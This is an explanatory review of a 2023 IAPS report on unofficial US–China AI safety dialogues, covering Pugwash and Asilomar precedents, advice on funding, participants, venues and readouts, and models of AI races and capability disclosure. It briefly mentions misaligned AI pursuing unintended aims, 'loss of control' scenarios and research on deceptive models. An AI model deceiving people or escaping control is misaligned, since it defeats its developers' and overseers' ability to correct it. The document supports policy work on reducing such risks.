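# The IAPS report on international AI safety dialogues: benefits, risks and best practices

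## What the report covers and why it expects dialogues to reduce AI risk

International AI safety dialogues are meetings at which people from several countries discuss how to keep advanced AI systems safe. Some are between governments, while others are between researchers and policy experts who speak only for themselves. *International AI safety dialogues* (2023) is mainly for the organisers of these unofficial meetings. Oliver Guest and Michael Aird, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wrote it with Fynn Heide, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. In the report, "organisers" means anyone who plans, funds or runs a dialogue, including facilitators, who chair discussions and help participants talk productively.

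The report is dated 31 October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted its AI Safety Summit. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, wrongly dates it 11 April 2025, perhaps because IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues* web page shows no date. Guest and Zoe Williams published a separate brief in May 2024 on what such meetings can discuss without leaking sensitive information.

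### Unofficial talks between rivals

Diplomats and scholars sort international talks into tracks by who takes part. Track I means official talks between governments. In Track II, nobody represents a government, though some participants may know officials well. In Track 1.5, officials attend in an unofficial capacity alongside experts from outside government. Guest and colleagues write about Track II and leave Track 1.5 to future research because there seemed to be less literature on it.

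The dialogue they have in mind has four properties:

- It deals with catastrophic or even existential risks from misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. The authors chose a narrow scope because people who try to cover every harm from AI have time only for the surface of each.
- It includes people from at least US and Chinese institutions. Both countries are among the leaders in building powerful systems, and they get on so badly that cooperation on safety is unlikely to emerge without help.
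- Nobody attends as an official representative of a government.
- Most participants have a technical background in machine learning or in AI more broadly.

The authors expect much of their advice to apply to other kinds of meetings, but they don't expect all of it to apply to talks between governments, which tend to turn into negotiations.

Even when dialogues exclude government officials, Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties, on average, than their US counterparts. They argue that the Chinese state has more influence over universities and companies and takes a more direct part in AI development, for example by funding the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental laboratory. They do not want organisers to exclude anyone on these grounds, but they expect the difference to limit what Chinese participants can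 say and affect how everyone else interprets it.

### How talking might lower the risk

The more modest of the two benefits Guest and colleagues expect is that people who influence AI development become better informed and more concerned about safety, and then make better decisions. For example, a researcher might change their view after hearing an argument or a finding at a dialogue, then return to a laboratory or university that may or may not listen. Guest and colleagues think much of a dialogue's influence would come from participants' private conversations back home, not from anything the meeting publishes. The effect therefore depends heavily on how much influence each participant has with their employer, which Guest and colleagues acknowledge will vary and may be low.

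The larger hope is that dialogues will help lead to deeper cooperation, such as AI treaties or a global regulator. Before officials take up such a measure, unofficial talks could clarify whether it is desirable and technically and politically feasible, and participants could start working out the details. Participants might also come to trust each other and agree more widely that the measure is worthwhile.

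International networks of experts connect the two benefits. Political scientists call such a network an epistemic community. Its members are specialists in different countries who share an understanding of a problem and can each explain it to decision-makers at home. Guest and colleagues think these networks helped governments cooperate on nuclear arms control. Their main example is the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Kraft and Sachse write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (2020) that the political scientist Emanuel Adler saw Pugwash as a kind of switchboard through which people made and maintained connections.

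A network like this might also ease each side's fear that the other won't take precautions. Suppose US and Chinese laboratories would each accept a burdensome safety measure if the other country's laboratories did the same. If each side expects the other not to follow, both hold back, even though both would prefer that everyone took the precaution. Guest and colleagues suggest that a readout, a public statement after a dialogue about what participants discussed or agreed, could weaken that expectation by showing that experts in both countries are worried. Ideally, the readout creates common knowledge, meaning that each side knows the other is worried and knows that the other knows this too.

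The IAPS report says only that this "might" help, and the caution seems right. US laboratories fear the conduct of Chinese companies and ministries, and a statement by professors is indirect evidence about that. Closer government ties make a Chinese signature more informative about official thinking, but they also make it easier for a suspicious American to dismiss the statement as government messaging.

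### Where the advice comes from

Little work existed specifically on AI safety dialogues, so Guest and colleagues drew on three other kinds of knowledge. They acknowledge a weakness in each.

The report takes many of its practical recommendations from handbooks on Track II diplomacy, mostly one by Heidi and Guy Burgess (2010) and one by Peter Jones (2015). All three are experienced practitioners, but they focus on violent conflicts, particularly between sub-state groups. Mistrust is common in both settings, but a dispute between armed factions differs greatly from a disagreement among machine-learning researchers about how to test a model.

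They also used their own reasoning and experience. All three specialise in the international or Chinese side of AI governance, but they concede that they have limited experience with safety dialogues. However, FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* credits Heide and Conor McGurk with helping to develop the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, which the ITU dates to 18–20 October 2023, less than two weeks before the report.

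Finally, they looked for past events that resembled safety dialogues, in what they call a non-systematic literature review. They wanted meetings that brought together people from countries with a strained relationship and aimed to reduce the risks of a powerful technology. They chose three: Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI ethics. Given all these limits, they tell organisers to depart from any recommendation whose rationale does not seem to fit their own dialogue.

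### Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Albert Einstein was among those who had signed it. Two years later, twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, met for such a discussion in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. By 1967 about 430 scientists had attended at least one of the Pugwash conferences, which still take place.

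The Pugwash organisers maintained that scientists, as scientists, could set aside national and political loyalties in discussion. Kraft and Sachse call this a myth, but one the project needed because it gave people a reason to come and keep coming. In practice, participants postured along national and bloc lines throughout. Communist governments picked scientists they considered politically reliable, briefed them before each conference and debriefed them afterwards. Western participants were freer to disagree with their governments but often came under suspicion for it, and critics called them naive or communist stooges. Guest and colleagues note that, as late as the Johnson administration, US officials avoided dealing with Pugwash for fear of political attack.

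Funding made this worse. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, says the founders wrote to wealthy people around the world and got mostly refusals and small sums. The Canadian-American industrialist Cyrus Eaton then offered to pay if they met in Pugwash, where he had a lodge. Eaton was on friendly terms with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, and liked publicity. That September a news agency quoted him announcing that "his" next conference would meet in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse, who wrote a separate chapter on Eaton, considers this the final provocation. The American members of Pugwash's own steering committee reacted most strongly and publicly broke with him. Independence was expensive for the US group, which estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963 and in most years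 got by on about half that.

Guest and colleagues report that Pugwash gets credit for contributing to two arms control treaties, the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They date the test ban treaty to 1962, but the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in August 1963.

Their evidence that Pugwash deserves credit is a literature review by the historian Paul Rubinson. Karnofsky, whose organisation Open Philanthropy funded the review, found its case fairly strong, partly because it cites people close to both negotiations who credited Pugwash directly, but he noted that a literature review is not a detailed case study. On the test ban, British Pugwash (2025) points to a 1962 meeting at which US and Soviet scientists developed the idea of "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. The idea addressed a technical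 problem that had a political obstacle behind it. But seismic monitoring matters most for detecting underground explosions, and the treaty banned every kind of nuclear test except underground ones, so the black boxes were not what made the final agreement work, whatever else Pugwash contributed in 1963. Kraft and Sachse also mention another unofficial channel, the American editor Norman Cousins, who acted as a courier between Kennedy and Khrushchev from October 1962 to August 1963.

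The missile treaty is a better test because *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2022), Rani's case study on the Effective Altruism Forum, examines the evidence step by step. The treaty limited each superpower to two missile defence sites. American scientists had come to believe that such defences were dangerous for two reasons. First, a rival's cheapest response to a missile shield is to build more warheads. Second, a shield works better against retaliation weakened by a first strike than against a full attack, so in a crisis it favours whoever strikes first. The claim is that the Americans persuaded Soviet scientists of this at Pugwash and in side meetings, and that those scientists then persuaded Soviet leaders to agree to limits.

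Rani finds strong evidence of persuasion among the scientists. The head of the Soviet delegation seems to have been deeply sceptical in January 1964 and more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. There is less evidence that the scientists' arguments influenced the Kremlin. Few records survive of the advice Soviet leaders received, and they had other reasons to sign, since they wanted an arms control success and may already have doubted that missile defence would work. Rani thinks it about as likely that the scientists' advocacy was crucial as that the leaders would have agreed without it. Much of this account relies on research by one political scientist, Matthew Evangelista. In their book on Pugwash, Christiansen and Simonen (2025) describe its impact on world politics as "modest".

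Rani found that Pugwash brought an existing American argument against missile defence to people who had not accepted it, rather than producing a new one. For AI, this fits the hope of spreading understanding better than the hope of inventing solutions together. Rani also found that Soviet participants could take the argument to their leaders because they had excellent access to them. Scientists under a centralised regime could reach people in power more easily than their freer Western colleagues could, which Evangelista calls the "paradox of state strength". Guest and colleagues treat the government ties of Chinese participants mostly as a complication, but on this evidence those ties may be the most valuable thing about including them.

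The comparison with Pugwash is also imperfect. Chinese scientists had little involvement with Pugwash during the Cold War, and the report suggests that the Soviet Union of that time is the better model for China today. Pugwash was also not purely Track II. Western governments began sending their own advisers in about 1960, and Rani counts Track 1.5 meetings among its activities. It is therefore a little awkward for the report to exclude Track 1.5 dialogues while using Pugwash as a precedent.

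### Asilomar, the workshops, and what three cases can support

In 1975, scientists met at Asilomar to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources and which many people then saw as a dangerous new technology. They drew up safety guidelines, and the US National Institutes of Health and similar bodies abroad adopted their recommendations. Asilomar is a clearer example than Pugwash of experts reducing a risk by talking, but it is hardly an example of rivals talking. Guest and colleagues counted 86 participants from US institutions and 53 from elsewhere, of whom only 12 came from countries not allied to the United States: six from Switzerland, five from the Soviet Union and one from Poland.

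The Cross-Cultural AI Ethics and Governance Workshops, held roughly yearly since 2019, bring together participants from Eastern and Western countries to talk about AI. The workshops do not centre on catastrophic risk, and Guest and colleagues attribute no change in policy to them. They mainly use the workshops to inform smaller points, such as how well participants can manage in English.

So only Pugwash clearly meets both criteria and has a claim to results, and it is famous largely because people believe it worked. A doctoral student of arms control commented on Rani's study that a researcher who picks a case for its success learns little about how often such efforts succeed. Rani replied that the study was meant to show how much a dialogue can achieve at its best, which matters if a few big wins account for most of the value. That answer is reasonable for a funder deciding whether to take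 a gamble, but less useful to an organiser who wants to know which practices made the difference. Pugwash had confidential discussions, picnics, well-connected scientists and the political thaw that followed Stalin's death, and one success cannot show which of these mattered.

Studying failures as well would help test whether a practice generally works. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study of US–Soviet efforts to reduce risk, deliberately includes some, such as Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each country let the other fly over its territory, which the Soviets rejected within two weeks. That was an official offer, not a dialogue, but the same method would suit Track II. Without such comparisons, the three cases can show that a practice is feasible and suggest why it might help, but not that it generally does. Guest and colleagues' appendix lists a promising comparison among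 the events they did not study as cases, namely unofficial US–China talks on nuclear security. Those talks involved the right two countries and a dangerous technology, so they fit the report's criteria better than Asilomar does.

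## How to plan and run a dialogue

Who pays, who comes and where they meet are the hardest choices to undo, and an organiser makes them before the dialogue begins. Guest and colleagues give advice on each, and the Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy shows some of the options in practice. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, an American non-profit, has run this series of meetings with Chinese partners since 2019. It covers semiconductors and data as well as AI, so it is much broader than a safety dialogue, but its organisers publish the conclusions and, in 2024 and 2025, named the delegates.

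### Money, people and place

Guest and colleagues suggest funding a dialogue through foundations that have no strong tie to a political party and no reputation for being hawkish or dovish towards the other countries involved, so that people in both countries see it as unbiased. If the funder seems biased, some people will refuse to come, some employers will forbid it, and the side that feels targeted will ignore the meeting's conclusions. Cyrus Eaton's money damaged Pugwash in the United States in this way. A neutral reputation is still hard to get, since some groups shunned Pugwash as too communist and others as too anti-communist. It helps to track refusals, because if the invited doves accept and the hawks all decline, the dialogue probably already has a reputation for bias.

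*Conducting Track II Peacemaking* (Burgess and Burgess, 2010), one of the two handbooks behind much of this advice, warns that people who depend on outside funding can become so keen to please the funder that they lose sight of local interests. It also tells outside organisers to find a local partner, which is not among the IAPS recommendations. Its example is a training session that the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach ran in Guatemala, where a participant told the two role-players that they looked like gringos, even though Lederach had studied the culture and spoke fluent Spanish.

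The Digital Economy dialogue has had a Chinese co-organiser from the start. Since 2022 that co-organiser has been the China-U.S. Green Fund. Its chairman, Xu Lin, leads the Chinese delegation and once worked at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. An American organiser would struggle to recruit a good Chinese delegation without a partner like this, but the partner's official connections could also give the Chinese state more influence over who attends.

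Guest and colleagues adapt their criteria for choosing participants from the handbooks. Participants should be honest and personable, follow the rules, and understand how hard the problem is but still want to solve it. They should be willing to look beyond official positions and be well connected to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence. As a group, they should also hold varied views of the other country, so that outsiders can't dismiss the meeting as a gathering of doves.

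These criteria can conflict. Burgess and Burgess point out that talking only to moderates will not change the minds of anyone more extreme, but that people with no interest in the goal tend to wreck the process, so they advise screening people before inviting them. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023), a review of evidence for the United States Institute of Peace, describes an "autonomy dilemma" in which participants close to officials have more influence and better information but think less critically. The review also reports that a dialogue achieves less when its ideas reach decision-makers on only one side, however well connected that side's participants are. So the Chinese participants' government ties may be valuable, but some of the American participants need similar ties to their own government.

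In *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, Xu and Sun (2024) complain that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few AI specialists or people from industry. They think this narrows the talks to geopolitics and national security, and that including scientists would make them less political and more likely to produce something practical, such as testing protocols.

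Xu and Sun give no count, and the Digital Economy dialogue supports only part of their complaint. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former director of national intelligence, led the Americans in October 2025, but soldiers and diplomats hardly dominated. The delegates included chip executives, engineering professors, investors, consultants and an insurance executive. But none of the 24 delegates gave a leading AI developer as an affiliation, and in the agreement they published afterwards, they recommended bringing AI companies into such dialogues.

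Former officials often take part in dialogues because they can informally brief their old colleagues in government. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes a series of meetings on military AI in which one participant, a former senior US official, explained that former officials can debrief old colleagues over a beer. The American team met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and planned to see them again afterwards. Former officials are therefore well suited to a dialogue meant to influence the Pentagon. They are less suited to the dialogue that Guest and colleagues have in mind, which works mainly through participants' own laboratories and universities, where a retired general would have less influence.

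Even an organiser who cares only about the United States and China has reasons to invite people from elsewhere. Other countries have important AI experts and regulators, and outsiders may see a meeting of two great powers as illegitimate. A wider mix might also make participants less inclined to treat the meeting as a contest. But agreement gets harder as the range of views grows, and the group can easily become unbalanced. Apart from the United States and China, India is the only one of the ten countries producing the most AI research that Guest and colleagues don't count as a clear US ally. If an organiser just invites the best foreign experts, Chinese participants may see them as additions to the American side. Inviting people from neutral or China-aligned countries would restore the balance, but the group might then have less expertise.

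The Digital Economy dialogue avoids the problem by staying bilateral. The National Committee describes the participants as evenly divided. The 2024 meeting in Washington had ten Chinese delegates and eleven Americans, but the meeting in Beijing a year later had sixteen Chinese delegates and eight Americans. Delegates don't vote, so the imbalance matters less than it would in a voting committee, but a small delegation has fewer specialists to cover the topics.

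A recurring dialogue also needs a policy on who returns. Newcomers form new relationships and can supply missing expertise, while returning participants know the rules and each other. In Beijing, seven of the eight Americans had attended the previous year's meeting, compared with half of the Chinese delegation. Three of the eight Chinese newcomers worked on AI strategy or governance, areas where new participants can fill gaps.

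People who are new to one dialogue may already take part in others, though. One of those three, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, appears in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) as the Chinese counterpart in a separate dialogue series on AI and national security. Burgess and Burgess warn that when many organisers recruit the same few people, those people burn out from repeating themselves to one another.

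Guest and colleagues follow Peter Jones, who wrote the other handbook, in recommending a location that is comfortable and easy to reach, offers chances to socialise, and gives neither side the symbolic advantage of being host. They suggest Singapore or Switzerland, and the military AI group chose Thailand. The Digital Economy dialogue has instead met twice in Washington, three times in Chinese cities and three times on Zoom. Alternating between countries evens out the home advantage over time, but each meeting then depends on the host country granting visas. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash, and in 2025 the Digital Economy delegates asked Washington to consider easing conference visas for Chinese researchers in AI and semiconductors. For a technical dialogue, a third country may therefore be the most accessible choice as well as the most neutral. Zoom avoids the need for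 visas, but participants miss the meals and walks during which, according to Burgess and Burgess, stalled discussions often recover.

Many Chinese AI researchers speak good English, but choosing only fluent speakers excludes some promising people. Interpreters slow the conversation down and need to know machine learning as well as both languages. Guest and colleagues suggest that experts write a shared glossary, partly because writing it is a form of cooperation.

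Experience in other US–China dialogues supports using the glossary. The Digital Economy delegates noted that the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) can mean either "safety" or "security" and does not exactly match American usage, so two people could agree to cooperate on it while meaning different things. In the military AI talks, the two sides meant different things by "lethal autonomous weapons". Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part, told DefenseScoop that they talked past each other until both wrote down their definitions. When the two sides quickly agree on a broad term, it is worth stopping to ask each for an example.

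The two sides also need to agree beforehand on what the meeting is for. The Biden administration held one official AI dialogue with China, in Geneva in May 2024. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls it "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what the talks would achieve. Organisers of unofficial dialogues can make the same mistake.

### In the room

People tend to see AI development as a race between the United States and China, and Guest and colleagues expect participants to come to a dialogue thinking this way unless someone counters it. They want participants to investigate a shared problem together instead of negotiating, which should lead to more accurate beliefs about the risks and make people more willing to work together later.

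A facilitator can start by asking what goals everyone shares, then use open questions, restate a person's view before answering it, and bring out agreement before disagreement. Technical sessions should help because technical questions more often have a right answer. But these sessions leave less time for policy, and participants set aside broader disagreements about the two countries, which also matter. If participants are reading out official positions that are already public, the approach isn't working.

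The military AI group had a similar problem. According to the anonymous former official, the Chinese side preferred to begin with broad principles, so the group worked through scenarios to get past this. In one, participants played two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, after a faulty algorithm had caused one country's weapon to kill a pilot from the other. They soon saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the country responsible had already done a lot of work on safety standards and transparency. The official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, and the group went on to discuss testing and how to investigate accidents. The account comes from one American and describes an American success, but the method looks easy to adapt to a laboratory accident.

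Guest and colleagues also recommend plenty of shared meals and excursions, since people who trust each other talk more productively and may coordinate better afterwards. Fisher and colleagues partly support this, drawing on research on violent conflicts between identity groups. Empathy and trust usually rise in dialogues that focus on relationships, but researchers don't know how dialogue builds trust, and some studies find that the gains reverse after people go home. Getting along well at the event is therefore weak evidence of progress, and whether participants are still in touch months later would be a better test.

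Trust can also break when a participant's employer does something the participant argued against. Suppose a researcher supports outside safety testing and the researcher's company then releases a model without it. The others may conclude that the researcher was lying, when in fact the company had ignored the researcher's advice. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to make clear from the start that participants may have little influence over their own organisations. This warning also stops people from taking a refusal to promise anything as bad faith.

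For the facilitator's own contributions, the report borrows a scheme from Jones, who took it from earlier scholars. It divides what a facilitator can add into three kinds of input:

- Theoretical inputs bring in outside knowledge, such as a research finding on alignment or a policy proposal that some participants may not know.
- Content observations interpret what people are saying, for instance by pointing out that two participants are using the same word differently.
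- Process observations are about how the meeting itself is going and what that might mean.

Jones gives an example of a process observation from a deadlocked dialogue. Each group thought that its own side's politics was messy while the other side's was orderly. Each therefore expected the other to take the first step, believing it could simply decide to. Jones pointed out that both groups held the same belief about each other, and this broke the deadlock. A US–China dialogue could have the same problem if the Americans assume that Beijing can simply instruct its laboratories and the Chinese assume that Washington and its large companies act as one.

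A facilitator sometimes has to decide quickly whether to step in. During a discussion of acceptable error rates in the military AI talks, a Chinese official proposed a safety level of 75 per cent. When the Americans objected, the official asked what the cost would be: one dead American? The former US official who told this story still wasn't sure whether it was a joke. A facilitator could ask what the speaker meant by a safety level, which might rescue the discussion, or let the remark pass and risk the Americans remembering nothing else.

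When the whole group is stuck, a smaller working group may do better. The organiser can pick people who have the right expertise or are likely to get on. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a broader group could not, because they share the experience of serving on submarines. Engineers who have run safety tests at rival companies might have a similar bond. But the rest of the group may then feel presented with a finished answer, and Guest and colleagues say elsewhere that dialogues generally work best when participants feel they are creating the results together.

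It is uncertain how much of this advice transfers to AI. The criteria for participants and venues, the three inputs, the working groups and the guidance on facilitators' conduct come largely from handbooks about violent conflict, where the relationship between the parties is a large part of the problem. AI researchers from two countries may get on well but be stuck because nobody knows how to test a system for some dangerous tendency. In that case, a facilitator who knows the research might help more than one who is good at calming hostility.

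Guest and colleagues are unsure whether their advice on building trust between participants and facilitators applies to safety dialogues. Their advice includes being open about one's motives for facilitating and not seeming judgemental, which can't do much harm. The same doubt seems to apply more strongly to the idea that a skilled outsider can get a stuck discussion moving by interpreting it. The evidence is limited even in the field this idea comes from, where Fisher and colleagues found that research on whether dialogues influence policy relies mostly on single case studies. The advice on venues and small groups probably applies best to safety dialogues, because it depends mostly on how people behave at meetings.

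### What to make public

Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The rule helps people speak more freely, keeps good proposals from becoming controversial because of who made them, and lets participants take ideas back to their employers. Guest and colleagues accept that it reduces accountability, and confidentiality can also make a meeting look secretive. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, thought that inviting journalists had prevented that impression and made the conference's recommendations more legitimate. Guest and colleagues think such openness usually matters less than candour, except where a dialogue needs wide public legitimacy.

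The rule offers little protection from governments. The former US official in the military AI talks assumed that every meeting included someone whose job was to collect information on the Americans, but didn't mind because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing. A Chinese participant who expects a colleague to report on the discussion is in a less comfortable position.

Guest and colleagues are undecided about whether to hide who attended. Secrecy lowers the political risk of attending and stops one controversial guest from harming the others' reputations. Burgess and Burgess describe organisers who keep whole processes secret because participants' own communities may treat them as traitors. But an unnamed participant gets no public credit for working on safety, and a statement from unnamed people carries less weight. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only participants who benefit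 from being named, and saying that the list is partial. Coverage of the Thailand meeting took a similar approach. Shanahan spoke under his own name, the other former official spoke anonymously, and both asked DefenseScoop to publish only after the meeting had ended.

The hardest choice is whether to publish a readout. A readout can show that experts in both countries are worried, and it can point to policies they support or questions they could not settle. But participants may talk differently if they know a joint text is coming. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology, took part in several unofficial AI discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Sacks says that people there could speak more candidly and felt no need to reach a consensus that would become public.

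The Digital Economy dialogue is meant to be both candid and credible. Its eighth round took place off the record in Beijing on 28–31 October 2025. The delegates then published the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), which lists every delegate's name and position at the end. The organisers send these agreements to the relevant agencies in both governments.

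On AI, the delegates recommended that neither country launch cyberattacks on the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure. They asked for official talks on AI safety and security, focused on testing methods that work in both countries. They also proposed that leading laboratories and safety experts hold a high-level dialogue on "loss of control" scenarios, free from bilateral pressures.

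This combines three of the report's options: confidentiality about who said what, full openness about who attended, and a detailed readout. The drafting also shows how to record where the delegations disagree without revealing which person said what. In the 2025 text, "Chinese participants" describe China's export controls on rare earths as a response to American controls on chips. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations published an agreement from the October 2024 round that went further, with separate passages on how each side saw the other government's conduct over the past year.

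Consensus still has a drawback. Because every delegate endorses every recommendation, the wording tends to be something nobody objects to. For example, one 2025 recommendation is that both sides "redouble efforts to find common ground" on the concepts of AI safety and security. The recommendation on cyberattacks is much more definite, so a joint text need not be vague. But outsiders cannot know what the delegates left out to reach agreement.

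Whether a readout is worth that drawback depends on whom the dialogue hopes to influence. If participants will persuade their own laboratories in private, a readout adds little and may make them more guarded. If the aim is to convince sceptics in Washington or Beijing that experts on the other side are worried, a readout is necessary and must name at least some participants, because sceptics will want to know who these experts are. An organiser who wants a readout should say so in the invitation, and say whether it will include names, so that people can decide whether to come and how freely to talk.

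## Choosing an agenda that does not leak secrets or feed competition

Participants leave a dialogue knowing what they heard there, even if organisers don't publish it. A badly chosen agenda could make them more eager to build powerful AI, show them how to do it, or reveal how far a rival has got.

The case for worrying about an AI catastrophe depends on future systems being extremely capable. Someone may accept only that part of the argument and start wanting their own laboratory or country to have such a system first. Guest and colleagues, and people they know, have repeatedly seen people react this way, at least temporarily, to hearing about large-scale risks. The evidence is anecdotal, but the reaction makes sense because the uses of powerful AI are often easier to imagine than the accidents, and participants who build AI may already be thinking about its potential.

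The IAPS report recommends that facilitators keep the discussion on accidents and spend little time on military uses, such as cyberattacks or detecting submarines. People tend to think of national security as a contest that one side wins at the other's expense, whereas an AI accident could hurt both sides. This advice suits a meeting of machine-learning researchers, but not the military AI group that met in Thailand, which made progress by working through a scenario about a weapon.

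### Giving away know-how

Dialogues could spread knowledge about how to build more capable AI, which Guest and colleagues call "capabilities diffusion", because safety and capabilities research overlap so much that a detailed conversation about one easily strays into the other.

Employers who expect this may stop their staff from attending. Diffusion could also speed up the most advanced developers, leaving less time to prepare for dangerous systems, and it could enable more groups to build them. More groups would find it harder to agree on precautions, and would be more likely to include a reckless or malicious one. Guest and colleagues add that slower progress is not always safer, and that wider access has the advantage of keeping power from being concentrated in a few hands.

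The IAPS report still argues that dialogues add little to the risk. A researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish a paper or speak at a conference. One who thinks sharing is wrong will presumably keep quiet at a dialogue too, especially in front of people from a rival country.

This argument works for researchers who are free to publish. It is weaker where an employer keeps results secret, and Guest and colleagues concede in a footnote that someone might be willing to discuss an insight they have not yet put in a paper or talk. Such secrecy is now an important feature of the industry, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) extends its economic model of AI competition to reflect the gap between what companies have deployed and what they have internally. A researcher at one of these companies may not be allowed to publish a result, so a private conversation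 abroad could spread something that a conference would not. The 2023 report would add to this risk by proposing a norm against always publishing everything right away, since the more researchers follow that norm, the more unpublished work a dialogue could spread.

A leak matters less if rivals would soon have caught up anyway. In *Second Key Update*, a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) estimate that the best models anyone can download are less than a year behind the best closed ones. With a gap that short, many leaked insights would probably save a rival months rather than years, though months could matter in a close race.

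Guest and colleagues suggest that organisers ban the sharing of specific technical insights that could speed up capabilities, invite people likely to respect the ban, and favour conceptual questions over technical details. They also suggest leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems, unless the dialogue particularly needs them. Leaving them out could limit the dialogue's influence, because these researchers are well placed to influence their laboratories in private.

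### Giving away how far a country has got

A participant can reveal that a system exists without explaining how to build it. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024) calls this "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means releasing information, against a government's wishes, about how advanced a country's offensive or dual-use AI is. Dual-use systems have both civilian and military uses. For example, a model that writes sophisticated code could also help with cyberattacks.

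Some participants might disclose this on purpose, believing that it builds trust. Others might do it by accident, for example while discussing which research areas their companies are investing in. A rival could use the information in several ways:

- If a country is known to have excellent AI for cyber defence, its rivals might invest in better attacks or compete in some other area.
- If the AI in a country's critical infrastructure turns out to be fragile, rivals know what to target.
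- Uncertainty about a country's military AI may deter its rivals, so removing that uncertainty could make them bolder.

Disclosure might also affect how recklessly countries race to build AI, but the direction of the effect is unclear. Guest and Williams cite two formal models that reach different results.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. Its system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1 and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

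Take two teams with *e* = 1, meaning each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster, and μ, which sets how much skill matters, at 2. The chance of disaster is 33 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and about 42 per cent if each also knows the other's. The risk rises because a leader who can see a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. But when *e* and μ are both 0.5, the risk is higher with private capabilities (78 per cent) than with public ones (67 per cent). Guest and Williams summarise this model as finding that disclosure is more dangerous, which leaves out this exception.

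Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model by adding luck. Writing *k* for *c* − *s*, they set the probability that state *i* beats state *j* at

1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*ᵢ − *k*ⱼ))).

The parameter *m*, or "decisiveness", measures how much a small lead improves the odds of winning the race. Public information can reveal that two states are far apart, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes them slash safety to win. The first effect is stronger unless *m* is high. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins, which amounts to making *m* infinite, so much of the disagreement stems from different assumptions about how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. Successive language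 models seem worryingly close to that description, though a surprise breakthrough could still change who leads.

The calming effect also depends on a state easing off when it learns it is far behind, and people may do the opposite. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development.

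Secrecy can also make it harder for rivals to slow down together. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed, and the risk of disaster grows as capabilities get further ahead of safety research. If a firm can hide its progress until deployment, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so it is more tempted to abandon the slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

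More information could also correct a false alarm. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. But leaks at dialogues may do this poorly, because what people say in conversation is hard to check and someone might hint at a secret project that sounds more impressive than it is. Guest and Williams suggest that a debrief afterwards might help participants notice if their impressions are skewed.

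They conclude that national security is a much more robust reason to worry about these leaks than racing is, which seems right given how much the models depend on their assumptions. Their concern does not extend to information that governments choose to release. For example, *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China exchange the locations of major data centres and updates on internal AI capabilities. Participants in an unofficial dialogue could discuss how such an exchange might work without sharing any of this information themselves.

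### A test for agenda items

Guest and Williams consider a topic low-risk if people can discuss it without non-public technical details of AI systems and without non-public information about anyone's level of capability. The first condition guards against the spread of dangerous know-how, which they call "proliferation", and the second against unintended disclosure. They group suitable topics into seven themes, though most themes also include topics that need more care.

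| Theme | Lower-risk item | Item that needs more care |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by developers | Lessons from introducing outside audits | Details of an audit that expose a model's design or training data |
| National governance | Whether to have one AI regulator or several | Which risks are most urgent, judging by unreleased systems |
| International governance | "Red lines" that no developer should cross | Which dangerous capabilities private experiments suggest are coming |
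| Non-proliferation | Norms about what researchers publish | How developers secure model weights |
| Safety risks in detail | Published research on deceptive models | A new problem seen in a private system |
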